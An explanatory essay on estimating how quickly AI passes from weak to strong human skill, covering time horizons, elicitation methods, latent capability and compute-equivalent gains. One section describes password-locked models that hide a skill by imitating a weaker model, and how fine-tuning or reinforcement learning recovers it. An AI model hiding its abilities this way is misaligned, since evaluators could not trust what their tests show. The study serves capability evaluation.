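# Latent capability or elicited performance: how to measure the speed at which AI crosses the human skill range

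## What is a crossing-speed estimate, and where does elicitation enter it?

A crossing-speed estimate is an estimate of how long AI takes to go from the weak end of human skill in a domain to the strong end. Researchers make these estimates for games, image recognition, software engineering and other domains where people and machines can take the same test. The estimates are evidence about how AI may progress in fields where machines have not yet caught up with people.

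AI Impacts, a research project that collects historical evidence about AI, made one such estimate for ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. In the usual test, a system offers five categories for a picture and scores a point if the right one is among them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image classifiers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained human, counting from an early network of 1998. They took 3 more years to reach the level of a trained human, and another 5 to reach their 2020 level.

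The lower human level in this comparison is the median score, 81%, of only five people, who were not randomly chosen and took the test without a time limit. Their scores ranged from 74% to 89%. The upper level is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest with 15.3% error, passed the lower level. A network with about 4.5% error passed the upper level in 2015.

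The *human range* in a domain is the span of skill between a stated weak human marker and a stated strong one. *Crossing time* is the time AI takes to go from the weak marker to the strong one, and crossing speed is its inverse. For ImageNet, where the markers are the median amateur and the trained annotator, the crossing time is 3 years. This excludes the 14 years before AI entered the range and the 5 years after it left.

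Chess and Go took far longer than ImageNet. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates about 49 years for chess. A program played at an Elo rating of roughly 800, about a beginner's level, in 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating as of 2020, in 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates more than 30 years for Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The early dates are uncertain because the 1957 rating comes from a graph whose author gave no source, and early Go programs were mostly not entered in the tournaments that would have given them ratings. Even with an error of several years, both crossings would still have taken far longer than ImageNet's.

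The length of a crossing affects how much warning people get between AI that is useful in a field and AI that exceeds its experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects the human range to be narrow, with a gap between an ordinary person and Einstein that is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explains that, if so, AI might match the ordinary person one day and Einstein the next. The record in board games suggests slower crossings. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, argues that if narrow programs usually take decades to cross the human range, general AI will probably need some time too. Grace allows for exceptions among easy or narrow problems, including narrow perceptual tasks, and ImageNet is arguably one of those. Grace also leaves open the possibility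 that general AI gains more from added hardware than chess programs do, which would make past crossings a poor guide.

### What has to be settled before a crossing has a date

Dating a crossing requires choosing the task, the human markers, the success threshold, the model, the elicitation, and the date assigned to the result. Even choices that seem minor can change the estimate. For chess, AI Impacts counts 49 years, ending in 2006. Ending the count in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, would give 40 years, but AI Impacts used the later date because winning one match does not establish a higher rating. The choice of human markers also matters. If AI Impacts had used the best of its five amateurs as the weak marker, AlexNet would not yet have entered the human range in 2012.

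Elicitation hardly comes up in these older cases. A chess engine is built to take in a position and return a move. Its owner can give it a faster computer or more time, but nobody has to work out how to phrase the request. A language model is general-purpose and receives its task as text, and the same trained model can score well or badly depending on the wording of the request, the tools it has and how much work it can do before answering. *Elicitation* is everything people do to get a trained model to perform well, and *elicited performance* is the score a model gets under a stated elicitation procedure.

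### Kinds of elicitation

The simplest kind is *prompting*, which means choosing the wording of the request, for example to state the goal more clearly, require a format or give advice on method. A tester can also add worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that should give short answers. The prompt first shows a question with a one-word answer, and the model continues the pattern. *Fine-tuning* can serve the same purpose by training the model further on many such pairs. This changes the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so the new behaviour persists when the examples are gone. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) describes a procedure for bringing an untuned model's outputs close to those of the tuned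 one by placing examples from the fine-tuning dataset in the prompt.

*Step-by-step reasoning* works because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Writing out the intermediate steps gives it more computation and a place to keep partial results. *Tools* such as a search engine or a code interpreter perform operations that the model does unreliably or cannot do. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the model receives the output as text.

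A *scaffold* is the program around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and check its work. It determines what text the model receives at each step, and it may divide one job among several prompts. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) sorted the techniques in a set of scaffolds for a weak model and found that the common ones included enforcing an answer format, routing different kinds of question differently, and forcing step-by-step reasoning. Only a minority of the scaffolds used voting among answers or separate checking passes. Format rules stop the model from losing points on malformed answers, so a score can rise a good deal without the model getting better at the underlying problem.

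*Repeated sampling* uses the randomness in a model's output by running the same task several times and keeping the most common answer, or one that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and the check always recognises a right answer, then k attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would succeed about 89% of the time with ten. Finally, a larger *token budget*, the limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, allows longer reasoning and more correction of mistakes.

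### The time horizon

Chess has Elo ratings and ImageNet has error rates, but most computer work has no such scale. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group in Berkeley that tests AI models, built one based on how long tasks take people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long the model itself works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

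*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between about one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length, though the researchers had to estimate the length of some tasks. Each model, running inside a scaffold, then attempted each task about eight times. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure, and for tasks with graded scores, the pass mark was a level representing human performance.

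The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the model's successes against the logarithm of human task time. With t for the task's length, the fitted probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are numbers estimated separately for each model. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate p follows by solving for t, which gives h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), as METR (2026) writes it in a note on its modelling assumptions.

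A 50% horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated sampling would help mainly with the mixed group, so putting the average success rate into the formula for k attempts would overestimate the benefit.

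Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A crossing time can be calculated from this rate and two task lengths. For example, going from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, or about 2.3 years at that rate. But the scale doesn't mark beginner or champion performance, because its reference group is skilled people who are new to the project. Anyone who wants a crossing time must still argue that certain task lengths represent weak and strong human skill.

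Equal multiples on the scale are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Crossing speed measured this way therefore depends on where the markers are placed.

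The choice of success threshold can also affect the estimated speed. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed percentage with the human baseline, measuring the task length up to which a model is more reliable than humans. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Part of the reason may be that human success also falls as tasks get longer, so where the human and model success curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the model moves the point where they cross to much longer tasks.

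The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons, which helps in estimating crossing speeds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the reanalysis changed only the treatment of the human times and kept METR's elicitation of the models.

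Measurements at the upper end of the scale are also becoming less reliable. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

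Elicitation enters before the main test begins. METR's staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold from several candidates and fix spurious failures. They then run the larger test set under token and time limits, and afterwards check whether the token budget was large enough. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models in the earlier results shared one scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. METR plots each horizon at the model's release date, regardless of when the test took place. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, for example, so Kwa and colleagues tested a later substitute, which OpenAI described as equivalent, and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date.

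### Two bases for the estimate

A reader's comment under Grace's 2015 post points out that strong human chess players are both talented and highly trained, and that the performance of a model fine-tuned for a task likewise reflects both general ability and preparation for that task. The commenter would therefore rather vary the quality of the general training, hold fine-tuning constant (at zero, for example), and see how fast AI crosses the human skill range.

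Extending that proposal to every kind of elicitation gives a *fixed protocol*, in which testers use the same prompts, tools, scaffold and budget for every model. Differences in score then come from the models and not from growing skill in using them, although a protocol may suit some models better than others. The alternative is *best-available elicitation*, which uses the highest score anyone has obtained from a model by a given date, by any method. This tracks what people can get out of AI at that date, so it combines progress in models with progress in using them. Both approaches measure elicited performance, which may fall short of *latent capability*, the best a trained model could do within a stated budget under any elicitation, including methods nobody has found. METR's practice is somewhere between the two, since it uses common tasks and a common fitting method but makes some adjustments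 to the scaffold to suit the model.

Under a fixed protocol, a model's score doesn't change apart from chance variation between runs, so AI can pass a human marker only when a new model is released. With the best available elicitation, an old model can also pass the marker months after its release if somebody finds a better way to use it.

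## What could "latent capability" mean, and can it be measured?

If better elicitation lets an old model pass a human marker, the model could in some sense have passed it all along. The concept of latent capability is an attempt to define that sense precisely.

### A definition in symbols

Take a fixed test, and let S(m, e) be the average score that model m gets on it under elicitation procedure e. Let C(e) be the cost of the procedure in money, computation or working hours. The latent capability of m at budget B is then

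L(m, B) = the maximum of S(m, e) over all procedures e with C(e) ≤ B

and its elicited performance at date t is

E(m, B, t) is the maximum of S(m, e) over the procedures e with C(e) ≤ B that someone has tried on m by date t.

E can rise over time but never fall, because trying another procedure can't lower the best score so far. Every procedure people have tried is also among those that define L, so the elicitation gap, L − E, is never negative. Suppose a model scores 40% with a plain prompt in January, 55% with a code interpreter in March and 50% with a clumsy scaffold in April. Its elicited performance in April is still 55%. If the best affordable procedure would give 70%, the gap is 15 points, but nobody can tell from these scores, because each one shows only that the model can do at least that well.

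This reasoning applies to true average scores, but testers only have estimates. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. A tester who tries 20 equally good procedures and reports the highest result will overstate the score by about 9 points on average, if the errors are independent. Scoring the winning procedure again on fresh tasks removes this bias, and METR's separate development set gives some of the same protection.

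Since L includes undiscovered methods, C(e) covers only the cost of carrying out a procedure, not the effort of finding it. A short prompt may cost a fraction of a cent to run but take years to discover. Anyone predicting what people will get out of a model next year therefore has to consider the search effort too.

### Why the definition needs a budget

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) imagines a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. With unlimited attempts and a check that recognises right answers, UNIFORM would eventually answer any question that has a written answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) avoids this result by counting a question as within a model's range only if the model's chance of success on a single attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between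 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, a model needs about 700 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

Repeated failures put an upper bound on a model's chance of success under the procedure tested. If that chance is p on each attempt, the chance of K failures in a row is (1 − p)^K, which drops below 5% once p is greater than about 3/K. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this rule to 128 attempts. If all of them fail, p is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. A different prompt or an added tool gives a different p, and the 128 failures are weak evidence about its value.

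Allowing unlimited fine-tuning is a bigger problem for a definition of latent capability than allowing unlimited sampling, because a developer could take a network with random weights and give it the full training of a leading model. Every large enough network would then have the latent capability of the best model that anyone could make from it, and the term would no longer distinguish a model that has acquired a skill from one that hasn't.

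A prompt can supply the skill it is supposed to bring out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if the model shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

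*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes a way to measure the effect of such help in models that handle images as well as text. The method splits a task into prerequisites and scores the model twice, once unaided ("natural capability") and once with the prerequisites correctly filled in ("intrinsic capability"). Suppose the task is to find the year of fastest growth in a chart, and one prerequisite is to read off the values. A high score with the values supplied shows that the model can compare them. Reporting that score as the score for the whole task would wrongly credit the model with reading the chart, which the tester did.

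### Eliciting or teaching

Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, because fine-tuning differs from ordinary training only in degree. But they accept that if a skill appears after very little fine-tuning, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest the amount of computation used in fine-tuning as a natural measure of how hard an ability is to elicit.

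*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* later measured how little fine-tuning is enough, by training only a small random set of weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each weight holds 16 bits, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. That is very little room to store a new skill, so most of what the tuned model could do must have come from the unchanged weights.

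Small amounts of data can have a similar effect, though only in some models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved slightly or got worse when fine-tuned on the same solutions. The most obvious explanation is that the large model could already reason and the small ones could not, but this comparison alone can't rule out that large models learn more from each example.

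Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure in bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for certainty. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each answer before it trains on that answer, and the researchers record the cost. The excess description length, or EDL, is

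EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_final)

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th training answer when the model first meets it, and ℓ_final is the finished model's average cost on new examples. The sum measures how much reusable information the model has absorbed from the training data. Random labels give an expected EDL of zero however long the training lasts, because nothing in them helps with new examples.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions at chance, with a loss of 1 bit per answer. After training on 1,000 examples, both have a loss of 0.1 bits per answer. The first model reached that loss after 5 examples, so its EDL is about 4.5 bits. The second improved steadily over all 1,000, so its EDL is about 450 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first model's fast improvement looks like elicitation, while the second's slow improvement looks like teaching.

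Donoway and colleagues use simple models of learning to explain why elicitation and teaching should differ so much. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already produce all three, one example may be enough to show which is wanted. Learning a skill with many unfamiliar parts takes more examples. If there are 100 parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to see them all. *Bits That Count* reports the same contrast in real language models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments linked this pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

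EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data, so a badly chosen learning rate can raise the measured EDL even when the model already has the ability. Learning the required answer format also produces an early burst of improvement that has little to do with the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Many real skills are probably mixtures of parts, and a model may have most of them and lack a few. In that case, no number of bits separates eliciting the skill from teaching it, so someone has to choose a threshold and state it. A failed fine-tuning run also doesn't prove that the ability is absent, since a better algorithm or better examples might have worked.

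### Competence and performance

The idea that a creature can have an ability it fails to show is much older than language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of long nested sentences, which English speakers lose track of because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar.

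Psychologists look for hidden competence by removing obstacles that might keep a subject from showing it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so the dropping may be due to poor motor control. If a subject still fails once an obstacle is removed, the case that it lacks the ability is stronger. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone concludes that this result makes it safer to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

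The conclusion about Nim is persuasive because few plausible obstacles were left. With language models, the possible obstacles are more numerous and less familiar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three kinds:

- *Irrelevant demands of the test.* Models often do worse when a prompt asks which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves.
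- *Too little computation.* One experimental model chose the wrong word to complete a sentence after a few internal processing steps and the right word after more.
- *Interference inside the network.* Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, can contain a general method for the sums while leftover memorised answers still spoil the results on new ones.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. As with an unlimited budget, people disagree about which aids "ideal" includes. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these, but Lewis and Mitchell found that performance dropped when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by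 analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do unreliably without a code interpreter. Whether the interpreter removes an obstacle or does part of the task depends on whether counting belongs to the skill. Further testing of the models can't settle that, so it has to be part of the task description.

Harding and Sharadin's account starts from a traditional analysis of human ability, which says that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. On their version, a model has a capability if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Trying in this sense doesn't require a will. An output counts as an attempt at a task if being directed at that task best explains the output. One way to check is to alter the input. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change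 when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that outputs 57 because it was instructed to do so for every question gives the right sum but fails the check.

The check matters because L and E count a high score however the model got it, even by illegitimate means. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions. They also discuss BERT, a 2018 language model that did well on tests of logical inference largely by using three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples written to defeat those rules. So a score is a lower bound on what the model can score on that test, but it is a lower bound on the skill only if memory and shortcuts can't produce the right answers.

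The account also helps explain why different kinds of elicitation work. Worked examples in the prompt make a model more likely to attempt the intended task, while step-by-step reasoning makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Harding and Sharadin admit one awkward case. Suppose safety training were so thorough that no prompt could get a model to attempt some harmful task. The model might still count as capable, since it would succeed if it tried, although most people would say the training had removed the ability. A definition with a budget handles this case more easily. If a little fine-tuning restores the behaviour, latent capability at that budget is high, and if no procedure within the budget restores it, latent capability is low.

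### Experiments with planted abilities

L is normally unknown, so nobody can tell how close a method comes to it. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by deliberately hiding an ability. They trained *password-locked* models, which answer well when a password surrounds the question and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The locked models had about 7 billion weights, and the weak model usually had 1 billion. The tasks were 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. They set aside 30% of the problems for these attempts and another 20% to measure the results.

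Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Scores came close to those with the password on every task except code criticism, where a large gap remained. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and demonstrations in one domain often unlocked another even when the two had different passwords. But training on examples from outside the locked domains unlocked little.

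The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed it but often scored far below what they scored with the password, however many demonstrations they got. This is a problem for measuring capability at the top of the human range and beyond, where good demonstrations are scarce or don't exist.

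The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell good answers from bad. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds, making 640 attempts in each and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that solved very few problems, which left few correct answers to reward.

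These results probably make recovery look easier than it usually is. The researchers had trained the models specifically on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover than a natural one. A password is also a very simple way to hide a skill. In a further experiment with tiny networks, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning. The experiments also covered only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so they don't show what tools and scaffolds might add. Even the score with the password is only a lower bound on L, because an untried procedure might beat it.

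### Can anyone put a ceiling on it?

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may always be a prompt that nobody has found. This gets harder as the elicitation budget grows. For example, someone might claim that the best current models could do 95% of today's AI research tasks if a strong team spent four years on elicitation, with a tenth of the computation that went into pretraining (the first and usually largest phase of training). Most people who follow the field would call this false, but the direct way to refute it would be to make the attempt, and even a failed attempt would leave other methods untried.

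Nobody makes such attempts, because developers replace their leading models within months and work on an old model is seldom worthwhile. The tasks people care about also change, from conversation in 2023 to long programming jobs two years later. And some methods may not exist yet when a model is assessed. The first public reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared only in late 2024. An estimate of an earlier model's ceiling based on the methods then in use would have left out this kind of training. Older systems are a better guide to what thorough elicitation looks like. Thousands of researchers spent years working with the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model BERT, and for those models E is probably close to L.

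One response is to estimate probabilities instead of seeking proof. A commenter in *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* thinks we can't get strict guarantees that hold against all future elicitation techniques, but can get a probability distribution over what a model will turn out to be able to do.

Past gains can supply evidence for such a distribution. A forecaster can take a model that is 18 months old, apply the best current methods, and see how far its score rises above its score at release. If it still falls well short of current models, the new methods did not make up for 18 months of better training. Repeating this for several models gives a rough rate at which new methods raise old models' scores. Gains that shrink over time would suggest that a model is near its ceiling, but they may also mean that people have lost interest in it, so the forecaster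 needs to know how much effort went into improving its score.

Trend extrapolation narrows the range most when the budget is small. People have often done work like a week of prompting and light fine-tuning, so there is a record to extrapolate from. The four-year project has no such record. It also involves far more training than the handful of examples or few thousand weights that were enough in the elicitation experiments, so much of the resulting capability would be taught rather than elicited. The sceptics are right that nobody can guarantee a ceiling on current models, but this project, their most dramatic example, would test what the models can be taught as much as what they can already do.

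A forecaster can give a latest date for when latent capability crossed a human marker, but can only attach probabilities to earlier dates. If a model passes the marker on a sound test, its latent capability had reached that marker by the model's release, even if the test came later, provided that the elicitation stayed within a budget too small to teach the skill. If every model so far has failed, one of them may still have the ability. The probabilities depend on the chosen budget and on the assumption that future elicitation methods will add about as much as past ones did. Past gains are weak evidence about whether another technique as important as reasoning training will appear, so a forecaster who wants to allow for one has to rely on judgement.

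## How can the same model cross a human marker after its release?

How often better elicitation takes an old model past a human marker depends on how large the improvements are compared with the progress between model generations. Raw scores are not enough for this comparison, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a quiz can represent very different amounts of progress. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore converted improvements into a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model.

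### Enhancements measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues surveyed what they call post-training enhancements: prompts, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The *compute-equivalent gain* of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a score as much as the enhancement does. The calculation has four steps:

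1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the gain.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations scores 40% on a test, and 55% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator needs 5 × 10^24 operations to score 55%, the calculator raises the score as much as five times the training compute would, so its gain is 5. This method assumes that both models were trained efficiently. If the first model had wasted half its compute, the method would underestimate the gain.

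Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on scores from other researchers' papers, which often allowed only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with about 7 times its training compute. On translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it could call a translation system.

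Most enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The cost of running the model often stayed the same but could rise a hundredfold or more. Three entries show the range:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
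|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use tools | More than 20 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought: prompting for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Verification: a fine-tuned checker picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

These numbers describe models and techniques up to 2023, and developers have since built some of the techniques into training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps without a prompt that asks for them, so step-by-step prompting can't give it the same gain again. The survey may contain an early sign of this, since Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation for step-by-step prompting with more recent models.

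A gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. More training compute improves a model at most things, while a calculator helps it only with sums. The most lopsided entry is InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-3 to follow instructions, which had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but only 1, meaning no improvement, on many other language benchmarks. The measure has no meaning for tasks that a bare model can't attempt, such as operating laboratory equipment, because extra training compute alone would never produce the same result.

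Davidson and colleagues did not know how large the gain from combining enhancements is. Two enhancements with a gain of 5 each would have a combined gain of 25 if they worked independently, but if both mainly prevent careless slips, the second adds little. One pair in the survey suggests that the combined effect varies by subject. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text had a gain of about 5 on science benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. With majority voting among many answers added, the gains were more than 6 in science and more than 2,000 in mathematics. Voting may therefore have added little in science and a great deal in mathematics, although the lower bounds don't allow an exact comparison.

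### From compute to months

A gain in compute can be turned into time by asking how long developers take to increase training compute by the same factor. If the compute behind leading models grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^T in T years. An enhancement with gain G is worth the T for which g^T = G, so

years gained = ln(G) / ln(g)

With fourfold growth a year, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth and a gain of 20 about 26 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the two figures fall to 12 and 22 months.

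New models catch up with an enhanced old model even sooner than these figures suggest, because developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. Researchers combine growth in compute and growth in efficiency as *effective compute*, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and a given result comes to need a third as much compute, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

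Efficiency progress is much harder to measure than compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, and the 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to factors between about 1.8 and 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at about 6 from a statistical model that relates models' capabilities to their training compute. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a factor of 60. Applying the formula to these rates gives:

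| Yearly growth | Worth of a gain of 5 | Worth of a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ×4 | 14 months | 26 months |
| Compute ×5 | 12 months | 22 months |
| Compute ×5, efficiency ×2.7 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Compute ×5, efficiency ×6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| Compute ×5, efficiency ×60 | 3 months | 6 months |

The sixtyfold estimate is a poor fit here because it depends on subjective weights for different capability levels and measures how little compute later models need to match an earlier one, not how fast the best models advance. With the more moderate estimates, a gain of 5 is worth about half a year and a gain of 20 about a year. These figures may be somewhat too short, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* counts any improvement that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. Its yearly growth therefore includes better fine-tuning and reasoning training, which are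 also the kind of enhancements that the formula is supposed to convert into time.

On these figures, one ordinary enhancement could take a model past a human marker that it missed by three months of progress, if the enhancement works on that task. A model two years short would need a gain of about 180, even with efficiency growing only 2.7-fold a year. Very large gains on a single test don't translate well into time. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 would equal more than three years of progress at that rate, but nobody would say that instruction training put GPT-3 three years ahead in general.

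### Old models with new scores

Step-by-step prompting gave an early example of models passing a human marker without any change to their weights. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 language and logic tasks from a larger benchmark to form BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that they left out every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. With step-by-step prompts, Google's PaLM passed the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. Suzgun and colleagues published these results in October 2022, about six months after Google announced PaLM in April.

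*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* then tested worked examples with logically invalid reasoning and found similar improvements on the same tasks. These examples can't have taught the models to reason correctly. More likely, they prompted the models to write out intermediate steps, which the models could already do well enough to benefit from.

An older model can also overtake its successor. Davidson and colleagues describe LATS, a scaffold that explores possible solutions as a branching tree, tests the code it writes and uses the results to choose which branch to extend. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a basic prompt containing a few examples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as training GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 made up for this difference with more compute at inference, since LATS used about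 80 times as much per problem as the plain model.

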